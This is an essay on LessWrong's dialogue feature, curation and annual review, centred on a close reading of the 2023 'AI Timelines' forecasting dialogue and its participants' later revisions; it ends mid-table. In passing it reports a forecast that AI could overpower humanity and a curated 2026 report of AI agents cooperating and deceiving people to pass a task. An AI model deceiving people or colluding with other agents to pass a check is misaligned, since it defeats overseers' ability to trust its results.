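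There is better evidence that scheduling was an obstacle. Habryka preferred dialogues in which both people wrote at once, which requires them to have the same afternoon free. One reader asked the team to add time zones or a calendar to the matching form because people on different continents struggle to find a common hour, and another found the online party too late. Participants could write at different times, but they would then lose much of what distinguished a dialogue from an exchange of comments. At the in-person event, where everyone was free at the same time, a small group produced six dialogues.

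However, that event also solved several other problems. The organiser had chosen a time, helped people to think of topics and brought together guests who were willing to write. At least some users on the matching page were willing to talk but had no topic, no date and no idea whether the other person cared. This was probably the main obstacle, and dialogues probably depended on someone to arrange them. Staff did this for the launch and the events, as Soares and Bensinger had for the MIRI conversations, and the software could not fully replace them. The evidence comes from a few weeks in 2023 and from unusually keen people, so this is a guess about everybody else.

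The commenter who was sad about the low use suggested a way to avoid much of the work of arranging a dialogue. When two users were already replying to each other under a post, the site could show them a button reading "Would you like to have a dialogue instead?" They would already have a partner, a disagreement and some sign that both were online.

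## Three published dialogues as records of reasoning

*AI Timelines* dates from November 2023, a month after the dialogue feature opened to everyone. Habryka spent three hours in a shared document with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. His three guests had each put hundreds of hours into forecasting AI, but their forecasts were decades apart, and Habryka wanted to find out why.

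Two other dialogues from 2023 are useful comparisons. One is an interview about doing research at MIRI, and the other is an argument about AI companies' safety commitments.

### Four, thirteen and forty years

Habryka asked when AI systems would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median forecast was four years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil recalled in a later conversation, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, that each forecast had been about three times as long as the one before.

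The question was about what AI could do, not whether employers would use it. Some readers missed this, so Kokotajlo explained in the comments that he expected AI would be able to overpower humanity well before it had replaced everyone at work.

Cotra and Kokotajlo both based their forecasts on computing power. Cotra had published a long report on the method in 2020, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains for newcomers. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, partly by comparison with the brain, and how fast the computation available to developers was growing. The method predicts human-level AI when the available computation reaches the amount required. The researcher Tom Davidson later extended the method to include the speed-up that developers would get from using AI in their own research.

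Habryka began by asking the participants which of their own beliefs the others would most disagree with. Kokotajlo said that he trusted the comparison with the brain less than Cotra did, and that he thought an AI could learn long tasks after training mostly on short ones. By his account, Cotra's model had put a lot of weight on training in which an average example lasted 10,000 to a million seconds. He thought 100 trillion momentary examples would be enough if combined with at most 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If a moment is one second, those long tasks only double the total amount of experience. Making all 100 trillion examples long would require 5,000 to 500,000 times as much experience as Kokotajlo's mix.

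Cotra replied that she now agreed with Kokotajlo on both points. If he had written an essay against her published report, he would have spent much of it attacking a position she no longer held.

The remaining disagreement was mostly about how much practical difficulties would slow progress toward AGI. Cotra thought AI systems were still poor at learning new things on the job and at coping with odd inputs, and that fixing this would take larger models or more tedious engineering. She had also expected better products by then. Kokotajlo conceded the point about engineering. He had assumed that at least one company would always take the fastest route to AGI, and said he had been wrong. But he thought this added a few years, not a decade.

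They then tried to quantify their disagreement. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do the remote jobs within three or four years, by which time companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on a single training run. Kokotajlo gave about 50%. Cotra remarked that this difference was "literally one bit of evidence", which is easy to pick up somewhere and hard to argue about. Measured in odds, it is slightly more, about 1.6 bits, because moving from 1 to 3 to even odds takes evidence that is three times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong. Her point still holds that two people can agree on nearly every consideration and differ by nine years in their medians.

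They made less progress on how much time to allow for delays. Cotra thought Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even when you allow for this. Kokotajlo answered that the law applies to plans imagined step by step, not to trends, and that nobody halves the slope of a solar power graph to allow for it. He could imagine AGI by 2025, so he had doubled the wait and arrived at 2027. He thought adding 15 years for the same reason would be implausible.

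### Erdil's missing half

Erdil partly agreed with Cotra, though his forecast looks extreme next to the other two. He gave an even chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he were sure of this, his forecast would be about the same as Cotra's.

This largely explains the 40 years. If the model has a one in two chance of being right, and in that case gives a 50% chance of success within 13 years, it contributes only 25% to Erdil's overall forecast. The rest has to come from scenarios in which something important is missing and nobody knows how long it will take to find. Erdil gave a one in three chance that the wait would be longer than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would be longer than 175. When Kokotajlo asked why the remaining work should take 30 years rather than three or 300, Erdil said he was mostly stating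 the odds at which he would bet, which is honest but gives a critic little to argue with.

The most promising candidate for the missing piece was what the group called transfer. Humans evolved to hunt on the savannah but now use the same brains to run companies. Cotra thought language models had nothing like this ability. The group imagined an AI that trains on several kinds of video game, then plays its first shooting game decently after an hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would change his views substantially.

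Cotra didn't expect such transfer soon, but she didn't think AI needed it to transform the world. She compared future AI programmers to grizzly bears, which catch salmon by instinct. She thought developers could train an AI so heavily on coding and research that it sped up both, even if it was hopeless at anything unfamiliar. Kokotajlo found this just as likely, and expected the gaps in its abilities to cause less delay.

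Strong transfer would have moved Erdil's view towards Cotra's and Cotra's towards Kokotajlo's, but Kokotajlo didn't consider it a crux for himself. Habryka recorded this in a closing summary, which all three approved. But in the summary at the top of the post, he wrote that strong transfer would move all of them substantially. Someone who reads only the top summary would get a simpler account than the one the forecasters approved.

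### The disagreement at its narrowest

Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a future in six stages and asked the others how likely they would think AGI by 2027 after seeing each stage happen. Their answers, in per cent, were:

| What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| 1. Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50 | 28 | 6 |
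| 2. Late 2024: it becomes a popular general assistant | 65 | 37 | 12 |
| 3. Early 2025: a larger model plays some new games decently | 70 | 50 | 15 |
| 4. Late 2025: it keeps learning from customers, and AI researchers say it has doubled their output | 90 | 75 | 30 |
| 5. Early 2026: it does nearly all of its maker's AI research | 95 | 87 | 95 |
| 6. Late 2026: superintelligence | 100 | 100 | 100 |

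Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% surprised another participant, who had expected someone with his views to think that even automated research would need another decade. Erdil explained that he took an AI doing all the work "by itself" to mean one that could run the whole laboratory, and he couldn't imagine such a system that wasn't already AGI. The other participant had pictured AIs doing the research and humans managing them. Erdil said that in that case he might raise his 30% only slightly, or not at all.

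They had started out 36 years apart and had now reached the fairly exact question of whether an AI that can do AI research without help can also do most other things. The other participant thought an AI might have one ability without the other, but Erdil didn't expect that. In an essay, his 95% would have stood as a point of agreement with Kokotajlo. Here it was found to be partly a misunderstanding because a puzzled reader could interrupt.

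None of the three announced a new median at the end.

### Unanswered points and private reasons

One exchange stopped sooner. Cotra said that the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecasts, which were also based on computing power, looked very good. Erdil, who admitted he knew them only second-hand, replied that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the brain around 2010. If it happened in 2037, Erdil said, the wait would have been 49 years instead of 22. He asked what was good about that, and nobody answered. A reader can't tell whether Cotra had a reply or had moved on to another point.

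The group also dropped one question entirely. Habryka had asked when humanity would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023, and Erdil said that his distrust of arguments for wild conclusions mattered most there. Kokotajlo suggested discussing remote jobs instead, and they never returned to energy. Readers took it up in the comments on *AI Timelines*, where one pointed out that world energy use had never doubled in much less than 20 years, and that a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. Kokotajlo answered that past growth in energy use was no guide to an economy designed by a million superintelligences. The same readers also tested Erdil's report that GPT-4 couldn't play noughts and crosses, and found that it could follow the rules but kept missing chances to win.

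Other steps were missing because somebody couldn't share them. Kokotajlo expected fast progress partly because he believed researchers still had plenty of easy improvements to make to AI algorithms, which was one of his main reasons. He was hesitant to give details, and suggested that someone who didn't work at OpenAI should sketch how a company might build AGI by 2030. Cotra recommended an unpublished document by Christiano on how AI might manage without transfer. Readers have to take these parts of the argument on trust.

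The choice of participants also limited the discussion. All three took computing power seriously as a guide to AI progress, and the most sceptical gave it a 50% chance of being basically the right guide. A commenter raised the more basic doubt that language models lacked the long-term memory and trial-and-error methods needed for even a week-long software project. Kokotajlo answered point by point and said he would admit to having been totally wrong about something if there were no significant progress on these things within four years.

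### What the three have said since

*AI Timelines* is unusually easy to check because the participants gave numbers and later discussed them again. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed it in early 2025, thought most of the disputed points were still unresolved. He found Kokotajlo's stages for 2024 somewhat too fast and Erdil's typical future much too slow. Erdil had imagined AI companies earning about $30 billion a year after ten years. Greenblatt calculated that OpenAI would reach that figure in about three years if its 2024 revenue of $4 billion kept tripling.

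Kokotajlo replied that he had never meant the six stages as his median forecast, which would have run about a year later, and apologised for not making this clear. He still expected AGI in 2027. Erdil cut his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30, mentioning revenue in particular, but thought AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he expected.

Cotra's timelines had become much shorter. Her forecast had already moved from the 2050s in her 2020 report to 2040 in 2022 and about 2036 in the dialogue. She then found that AI agents were improving at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, but she was still waiting for an assistant that could reliably book a flight. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, she told Kokotajlo that if such assistants had also arrived, her timelines would have matched his. Her comment is much more informative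 than a new date would have been, because it explains why she shortened her timelines and why she didn't shorten them further.

The stages have proved less accurate than the medians. In 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that the world had roughly reached the fourth stage, a few months late. Others thought it was somewhere between the third and the fourth, and one commenter suggested that the scenario would fit if every waiting time were 1.7 times as long. That would move the scenario's date for superintelligence from late 2026 to around the middle of 2028.

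By his own numbers, Erdil should then have raised his 6% to 30%. He didn't think the evidence justified this, and could no longer remember what he had meant by stage four when he gave the figure. He did recall warning in the dialogue that the stages were too vague to judge, and noted that this warning had held up better than his forecasts of progress, which were consistently too slow. The dialogue recorded his probability but not how he interpreted stage four. Two more sentences in 2023 would have prevented this, but Cotra was about to leave and the group was short of time.

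The latest statements point towards shorter timelines, though not always directly. Cotra now works at METR, which measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a success rate of about 50%. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year already looked much too low. METR had just estimated about 12 hours for one model, with a very wide margin of error.

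Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median date for when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) forecast that AI would probably outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed it down.

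Later that month, Erdil and Kokotajlo met again, this time on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel had planned a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he expected. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave a median of 2040 for "full automation" and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%.

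Erdil's first two dates, about 2063 and 2055, were for remote jobs only. The third, about 2040, is for full automation, which Patel's summary doesn't define. The term could easily include physical work, and it might mean that AI has taken over the jobs, not just that it could. If it covers all of that, Erdil's date for remote jobs must be earlier than 2040, and his view has changed even more than the three dates suggest.

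Their crux had also changed. Erdil now thought most of the disagreement was about whether AI systems could keep improving themselves through better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Habryka had raised almost this question in 2023, when he asked how faster engineers would help if computing power was the bottleneck. Kokotajlo had answered that a "software singularity" didn't need more computing power. That exchange between Habryka, Cotra and Kokotajlo took up a few paragraphs, and the summaries gave more space to transfer. The full text is therefore more useful than the summaries to someone reading the dialogue for today's argument.

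### An interview about working at MIRI

Bird Concept and Kwa (2023) used the format quite differently in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*. Bird Concept, the developer who later built the matching page, asked when Kwa had worked at MIRI, with whom, and on what problem. Kwa answered nine days later, starting with the dates. The work was full time from September 2022 to March 2023, then quarter-time until September 2023.

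This opening tells readers how long Kwa was at MIRI and how recently. People reading about a workplace need to know this, and insiders tend to forget to mention it. An essayist with a point to make about MIRI would probably have started with something else. The conversation then turned to how the research group worked and what it was like to communicate in the style of Nate Soares. Other members of the group joined in, and their accounts appear next to Kwa's. In a joint essay, they would have had to agree on one version of events or leave out whatever they saw differently.

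One of the questioners later wrote that the impetus had come from Kwa, and that the two staff members involved had mostly helped to get the material into writing. Many people may need that kind of help. Plenty of researchers leave an organisation with opinions about how it works, but few write 3,000 words about them for strangers.

Readers also disputed Kwa's opinions about research methods. MIRI uses the word "deconfusion" for early work that tries to make a problem clear enough to study. A commenter on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* felt strongly that this work deserved investment and disagreed with many of Kwa's specific claims against it, including one from neuroscientists Kwa had talked to, that a scanner able to measure individual neurons would revolutionise their field. The commenter still thought it reasonable for Kwa to prefer more concrete problems. The dialogue has 178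 points and 54 comments in the listing of Kwa's posts, so a dialogue could start a substantial discussion when readers cared about the subject.

It is harder to judge what stayed private here than in *AI Timelines*, where Kokotajlo said he was holding something back. The dialogue appeared on 2 October, almost four weeks after the first question, and until then all participants could reword or delete their own answers. People writing about colleagues and a recent employer have obvious reasons to do so. The dialogue also has no conclusion. According to a note at the top, it was unfinished and more replies might follow.

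### How voters ranked dialogues and essays

The annual review allows a rough comparison between dialogues and essays on the same subject. Raemon's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) numbers the posts from zero, so the dialogue *AI Timelines*, at number 8, came ninth. An essay about what a compute-based model implies for the speed of AI progress came 12th, and another on when AGI will come and what to do about it came 108th. Zack M. Davis's argument between two invented characters also ranked below *AI Timelines*, at 15th.

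The third dialogue ranked much lower, at 176th. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka and Greenblatt discussed AI companies' commitments to have particular safety measures ready before their models reach particular levels of capability. Three other posts on these policies also ranked low: a post on Anthropic's own policy was 152nd, *RSPs are pauses done right* was 158th, and *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* was 210th.

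The two essays have opposite verdicts in their titles, while the dialogue's title is a question. Voters ranked the dialogue between the two essays, although its title might have been an advantage with readers who hadn't made up their minds. None of the four came near the top fifty, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the format.

Kwa's dialogue isn't in the results. Neither is the one between Holly Elmore and Rob Miles, which traders had expected to reach the top fifty. The high rank of *AI Timelines* is therefore weak evidence about dialogues in general. It had three well-known forecasters, a question that nearly everyone on the site cared about, and a moderator who wrote two summaries.

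### What an essay does better

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* covers much of the same ground in a few paragraphs. Scott Alexander wrote it after someone misinterpreted his views, so that he could refer people to a single page. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge work and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He explains his basic argument and why AGI might arrive earlier, later or much later. He forecasts separately how long AI will take to spread through the economy, a distinction that would have prevented confusion among some of Habryka's readers.

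This is useful to anyone who wants to know what Alexander thinks. *AI Timelines* has no equivalent page for Cotra or Erdil, so readers have to collect their views from replies to other people's questions. The dialogue is also repetitive. The participants often copied the passage they were answering, so Habryka's question about whether governments might slow AI down appears three times. They wrote for each other and assumed most of the technical background, although Habryka explained a few terms. The member of the site team who recommended it to readers was glad of the opening summary, because dialogues could be "a little tricky to wade through". One reader asked for a more specific title, since this was unlikely to be the last discussion of AI timelines.

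But the essay is weakest at examining doubts about its own forecast, which the dialogue does best. Alexander attributes part of his probability for dates after 2045 to the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". Erdil had the same worry, and in the dialogue he had to say how likely it was, what he thought might be missing, and what he would need to see to change his mind. Alexander may have equally good answers, but nobody was there to ask for them.

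Kokotajlo's experience since then supports a mixture. He and others have repeated the six-stage exercise several times, now asking each participant to write a median scenario. Participants told him that writing the scenario was more valuable than the discussion afterwards, so later sessions have been mostly writing. Greenblatt thought the dialogue's most important effect might have been to start this practice, though he wasn't sure how many people had changed their minds as a result.

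## Curated posts: selection by the site team

The site team curated *AI Timelines* and the first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky. A curated post gets a star beside its title and a place near the top of the front page, and subscribers get an email about it. According to the LessWrong FAQ, moderators choose an average of three posts a week that seem to them "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". At that rate, about 150 a year, they would have curated between 3% and 4% of the about 30,000 posts that users wrote between 2017 and 2024.

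Moderators curate only frontpage posts, which must be relevant to the site's main interests, likely to still matter in a few years, and written to explain rather than persuade. Posts about the community and about most divisive topics stay on authors' personal blogs instead, where readers can still find them.

Editors of the first version of LessWrong could similarly promote a post to the front page. After the relaunch, *1/9/2018 Update Frontpage Views* (2018) still used the word, describing how moderators discussed new posts and chose some to "promote" to a curated section. The section changed slowly so that more people could keep up with it. After a post was chosen, one of the moderators explained the choice in a brief comment.

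The same page explains that the rule about persuasion exists because people who get a platform tend to start using it to persuade, which gives them a reason to exaggerate and present one-sided evidence. The developer who wrote this accepted that the line is fuzzy and that people sometimes have to persuade each other, for example to donate or to stop doing something harmful. But the team wanted to keep such appeals separate from the places where people were trying to work out what is true.

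### Reasons in a comment

Moderators still post their reasons under each curated post, sometimes frankly. One moderator picked an essay in 2026 partly to take a break from the news. The same moderator was reluctant to curate another post because of its off-putting length, but did so after Raemon, a colleague, said privately that the length was warranted. In a notice about an essay criticising Bayesianism (the view that beliefs should be probabilities that people revise as evidence comes in), the moderator regretted not having read all the sources the essay cited.

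Moderators don't have to agree with a post to curate it. One moderator compared curation to an upvote rather than an agreement vote. Moderators can also stretch the rule that curated posts should be of lasting interest. In 2026 the moderator curated a news report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents had cooperated and deceived people to pass a task. The moderator expected people to still find the report interesting in five years.

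There doesn't seem to be a published breakdown of curated posts by type or author, but 16 notices that this moderator wrote between 2024 and 2026 give a rough idea. Judging by their descriptions, 13 were for essays or explainers, and the others were for a research agenda, the Hugging Face report and a set of old wiki pages. None was for a dialogue, but other moderators may choose differently, and people were writing few dialogues by then.

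### Email and audio

In January 2025 the mailing list had over 30,000 subscribers, and more than half of them typically opened the email. A curated post could therefore reach at least 15,000 people, many of whom might not have visited the site that week. If a moderator curates a post a week after it appears, these readers can join the discussion while its author is probably still answering comments. But the team doesn't seem to publish figures on how many of them comment, so it is hard to say how much discussion the email adds.

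Since 2022 people have also been able to listen to curated posts. *Announcing the LessWrong Curated Podcast* introduced recordings by Solenoid Entity, who already narrated Scott Alexander's blog. The team later switched to a machine voice because it had less money and the cheaper method could cover far more posts. Some listeners stopped listening, including one whose only regular contact with LessWrong had been the podcast. This listener found the essays confusing because of the machine's unnatural emphasis, and activated an account just to ask what was going on.

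A member of the team agreed that human and machine readings belonged in separate podcasts. In April 2024 LessWrong was releasing human recordings of some curated posts alongside the machine ones, and asking for donations to keep them going. According to LessWrong's page for the podcast, it also grew to include every post with at least 125 karma, so listeners now get posts picked by voters as well as those picked by moderators.

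### Pointing readers to the comments

Curation recommends a post, but readers see the argument in the comments only if they scroll down, which a moderator sometimes encourages them to do. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, by Jacob Hilton, sets out the plans of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano once headed. ARC wants a mathematical way, less strict than a proof, to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Hilton's diagram shows these "heuristic explanations" as the basis for several practical goals, such as noticing when a network is behaving unusually.

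Dmitry Vaintrob liked the research but objected to the diagram. As Vaintrob understood it, ARC was mainly studying how to decide which parts of a system to treat as independent of each other, or as noise. Vaintrob thought this was useful but saw little evidence that a general theory of explanation should come from it. Vaintrob compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who believes that cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells, can underlie all physics. Cellular automata may be well worth studying even if Wolfram is wrong about that.

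Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began, and admitted that the reply did not fully rebut it. Hilton then distinguished four versions of ARC's approach, and was comfortable defending the loosest but thought ARC had focused too much on the most specific.

Vaintrob answered with a list of cruxes. One was how to judge mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI models. Hilton had written that the field had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob agreed but thought this was the wrong test, because by that test Darwin would have got no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops. Ryan Greenblatt objected to one of Vaintrob's examples of progress in the field, and Vaintrob basically agreed and qualified the claim.

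The moderator who curated Hilton's post had not read all of ARC's research and did not feel particularly qualified to comment on it, but the notice included a link to Vaintrob's critique and Hilton's praise for it. That helps later readers, and is probably as much as a non-specialist can do in a few paragraphs. Still, readers had to follow the link to learn what the critique was, or that Hilton had accepted part of it. In a notice for another post, about using prediction markets to make decisions, the same moderator only suggested looking at the comments because there was some debate there.

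An EA Forum user asked in *Would people like to see "curation comments"* whether readers wanted comments that picked out the key points from a long thread. The user felt too intimidated to read through such threads, especially a few days late, and pointed out that a popular reply deep in a chain may never rise to the top. Such a comment would have helped under Zhu's FAQ, for example. But somebody would have to read the whole thread first, which takes much longer than choosing a post to curate.

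### Elmore and Miles on protest

In October 2023, soon after the dialogue feature opened to everyone, a moderator tried to curate *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, in which Elmore, Miles and jacobjacob discussed whether people worried about AI should protest in the street. Elmore organised protests for a pause in AI development, and Miles had taken a sign that read "Careful Now" to one. jacobjacob had brought them together because protests might be important and the two might disagree about them.

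Miles didn't see how anyone could be confident enough to campaign. It felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy that had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Elmore replied that much less fits in a slogan than in an essay, and that people take a broader message from it anyway, that AI is dangerous and that it is possible not to build it.

Miles then described something closer to a crux, his view that most technology had been good, including most AI so far, and that society could usually fix technology's faults as they appeared. He thought AGI was different because it might achieve its own goals rather than people's. So he didn't want campaigners to mix the case against AGI with complaints that would apply equally to the internet, because opponents could answer the weakest argument and appear to win. Elmore accepted that this happens in debates but wasn't sure it weakened a public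 campaign.

Miles later said he was convinced that pausing was better than not pausing. He still doubted that campaigning for a pause was better than not campaigning, because politics is so chaotic that actions often have the opposite of their intended effect. Elmore had recently spoken to a fellow organiser who was surer about campaigning for a pause than about the pause itself.

Part of their disagreement was about taste. Miles admitted to an impulse that "advocacy is dumb". He compared careful reasoning to making computer chips in a clean room, and politics to mud wrestling. He feared that people who phrase things to win will forget why they did so and believe their own distortions. LessWrong gives a similar reason for keeping persuasion off its front page. Elmore thought people could switch between careful reasoning and politics, and said his attitude rather hurt her feelings because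 she wanted to be accurate too. An essay for or against protests might well have left this out, since few authors would argue from an impulse they only half endorse.

By the end, Miles was inclined to think that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy was itself a failure of rationality, though he wasn't fully convinced. He still didn't want to do advocacy himself, but he wanted somebody to. Elmore had long suspected that many people shared his reaction but wouldn't tell her, so she had never been able to discuss it with them.

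The dialogue between Elmore and Miles has 162 points and 30 comments in the listing of Miles's posts. In the comments, one reader argued that the benefits of ordinary AI were trivial next to the danger, and that nobody would visit their family on a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Another replied that ordinary AI was more like texting the family instead, and that campaigners should take care not to stop that too. Someone else asked why the dialogue had ignored Russia and China, which might use a Western pause to get ahead. Nobody seems to have answered that comment, although it raises one of the most obvious objections to a pause.

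### An email built for essays

The moderator's notice began with "Curated". The moderator thought the topic was important and suspected that much of LessWrong users' distaste for advocacy was bias. But they also saw risks, and asked for a follow-up dialogue on how a movement could campaign without damaging its habits of reasoning.

An update at the end of the notice postponed the curation by two or three days because curation emails looked "a bit broken for dialogues", and the team wanted to fix this before emailing more than 10,000 people. During the delay, the moderator suggested adding highlights at the beginning or takeaways at the end, perhaps written by someone else, since the participants might not know what others had found valuable. A month later, Habryka added both highlights and takeaways to *AI Timelines*.

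The team had given dialogues their own editor, notifications and section of the front page, but dialogues broke the curation email, which was older and had worked well enough for essays. The fault was small and probably easy to fix, but layout matters more in a dialogue than in an essay, because readers can't follow the argument if they can't tell who is speaking. Posts copied from the EA Forum also broke the email, so the team later decided against formally curating an essay from there. The moderator left up the notice recommending it, so visitors could see the recommendation but subscribers did not receive it.

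These problems suggest that a new format has to work in the email and the podcast as well as on the site. The team may not think to check this until somebody wants to recommend an example. Highlights would have helped, since email readers and podcast listeners can't easily skip around in a long conversation.

### A few people's taste

One reason to leave these choices to editors is that votes have their own biases. In 2026, a moderator deliberately passed over several good posts about the week's news to recommend something that people may still want to read later. The same moderator curated an explanation of a theorem that proves far less than its title suggests, and that other researchers may have cited without checking. Such a post is useful but might not attract many votes. Moderators also give reasons, which readers can dispute in a way they can't dispute a karma score.

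However, the team that chooses posts is small, and its members know each other well. One of the 16 notices was for an essay by Raemon, the colleague whose opinion had settled the choice of the long post. The essay may well have deserved curation, and the moderator praised Raemon's work openly, but an outsider with an equally good essay had no friend on the team to notice it. The moderators also don't always coordinate. The team once revoked a curation because another post had been curated five minutes earlier.

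The team's views about AI may also affect what it recommends. In 2025 it changed the site's theme to promote MIRI's book on AI risk before publication. The moderator at first felt that this amounted to endorsing the book's message. They later thought it was mostly the normal promotion of good writing, but gave a 5% to 20% chance that the team had put in extra effort because it agreed with the book. Agreement has probably affected some curation decisions in the same way.

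Readers can only partly check the moderators' choices. The list of curated posts and the reasons for choosing them are public, but moderators don't normally explain why they passed over other posts. A post they overlook may still be recognized in the annual review, but that comes at least a year later, when the people who might have argued with it may have moved on.

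## How the annual review works and who votes in it

Each December, LessWrong users begin reviewing the previous calendar year's posts, which are by then roughly one to two years old, to decide which have lasting value. They nominate posts, review them in writing and vote, which takes about two months in all. LessWrong describes the process as "kind of like our site's peer review process", but unlike a journal's referees, the reviewers choose what to review, publish their reviews under their usernames and assess work that people have already read.

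The first round, on posts from 2018, ran from November 2019 to January 2020. Users wrote 207 nominations, which left 75 posts for the vote, and 39 people wrote 120 reviews. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. According to Ben Pace's report of the results, *2018 Review* (2020), 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, or about 14%.

Pace said the project was meant to let everyone know what the community thought of particular posts and of its own progress, give authors better long-term incentives, and produce a "Best of 2018" collection. It was still an experiment, and a team member warned in the comments that the team had not yet decided whether it was worth repeating.

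Karma is a poor guide to which posts will last, because readers tend to upvote what is exciting and comment on what is controversial. After a year the excitement has faded, and people know whether they ever used the idea. One member of the team thinks LessWrong needs some other way to check whether its favourite posts still make sense, because most questions on the site can't be settled by a quick experiment. The same person is one of the team's sceptics about the Review, and says the team argues every year about whether it is worth the time. Another organiser is most excited that, as a side effect, people spend two months thinking about how different ideas fit together.

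The review's results clearly differ from the karma rankings. If they didn't, the effort would be wasted. In the comments on *2018 Review*, a user calculated that the correlation between a post's karma and its vote total was 0.36, or 0.43 without one post that voters had marked down heavily because of its author. Karma accounted for only 13% to 18% of the variation in the vote. In *2019 Review* (2021), Habryka wrote that there had been little correlation in either year, which slightly understates it, and that he trusted the results much more than a list sorted by karma. Some overlap is unavoidable, since people vote mainly on posts they have read, and posts with high karma have more readers.

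### From nomination to final vote

The process now has three phases. For two weeks, users cast preliminary votes, and posts with at least two positive votes go forward. Users then have four weeks to write reviews. Posts with at least one review reach the final vote, which lasts another two weeks. In the 2023 Review, the organisers asked conscientious users to spend about half an hour on nominations, write five short reviews and vote on at least six posts.

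Anyone can write a review, but voters normally need an account created before the year under review. Someone who joined in March 2023 could not vote on posts from that year, even if they had debated them in the comments. *Vote in the LessWrong Review* (2024) required accounts created before 2021 for voting on posts from 2022, though this may have been a mistake.

Established users also have extra influence before the final vote. In the 2021 Review, the team added a page that asked people to review three posts and showed them ten that nobody had reviewed. According to *The 2021 Review Phase* (2023), the team chose these ten by the preliminary votes of users with more than 1,000 karma. A post liked mainly by newer users was therefore less likely to appear there, and without a review it could not reach the final vote.

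Another problem is that hostile reviews count towards the review requirement. A critic who writes the first review of a post therefore helps it into the final vote. The critic can wait for someone else to write a favourable review first, but that is inconvenient, and the criticism may never appear. One user suggested letting reviewers mark a review as critical so that it wouldn't count. This seems sensible, since the critic's reasons are useful to later readers whatever happens to the post.

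Another user proposed an "anti-review" to find posts people had loved that turned out to be false or badly confused. Someone replied that anyone can already compare the most upvoted posts with the review results and see which ones nobody defended. That comparison identifies the posts but doesn't explain what was wrong with them. A newcomer who follows a link to a popular post that wasn't nominated will see its high karma and no warning.

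Since the 2023 Review, users have also been able to nominate writing from other sites by submitting a link and a short review. The team wanted the results to cover more of the AI safety literature, much of which appears elsewhere.

### Books, prizes and the Best of LessWrong page

The best posts from each of the first three rounds went into printed books, titled *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, *The Engines of Cognition* and *The Carving of Reality*. The team mostly worked down the voting results until it ran out of room, skipping posts that didn't suit print, such as a very long annual comparison of AI charities. LessWrong lists no book for later rounds. In 2024 the team instead made a web page, first called LeastWrong and now Best of LessWrong, for the top fifty posts of each year. Every post was given artwork, and one reader worried that people would read posts because they liked the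 pictures.

The annual review has also included money for posts and written reviews. For the 2020 Review, Lightcone set aside $10,000 for top posts and offered to match up to $5,000 in donations from users. Users gave $1,770, which brought the matched pool to $3,540. Another $3,600 went to 22 people who had written reviews. For the 2022 Review, the team awarded prizes of $50 to $200 to 31 of the 227 reviews. The prizes add up to $2,900, but two winners did not get theirs because the team had already paid them to write reviews.

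The team treats the vote as strong advice but keeps the final say. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (2023), Raemon gave $800 to each of the two leading posts and $600 to each of the next group. The first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky went into the $600 group although its vote total was a little low. Raemon found it fairly hard to read but thought it had started some of the most important conversations in the field. Raemon also invoked "dictatorial power" to refuse a prize to the popular post *Elephant seal 2*, which came 39th. Raemon wasn't sure how much the prizes motivated anyone, since many of the winning authors already had jobs that gave them time to write.

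The 2023 Review made reviews easier to find, which may do more for the record than the prizes. Earlier reviews tended to get lost in the comments, where someone who followed a link to the post years later might not notice them. Now any review with at least 10 karma can appear beside the winning post on the Best of LessWrong page and when the front page features the post. Critics who fail to persuade the voters can therefore still reach people who read the post because it won.

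The team has also experimented with prediction markets on which new posts will do well in a future Review. A good market would help readers judge a post's lasting value long before the vote. But the prices can be badly wrong, as they were for the dialogue between Elmore and Miles.

### How a vote works

In the final vote, each user has 500 points to spend. Users can give a post a score of 1, 4 or 9, or the same scores with a minus sign for posts they consider misleading, harmful or unimportant. According to Raemon's voting guide, *2020 Review* (2022), a score of *n* costs (*n*² + *n*)/2 points, whether it is positive or negative. The costs were the same in the 2024 Review:

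| Score | Meaning | Cost in points | Maximum number within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
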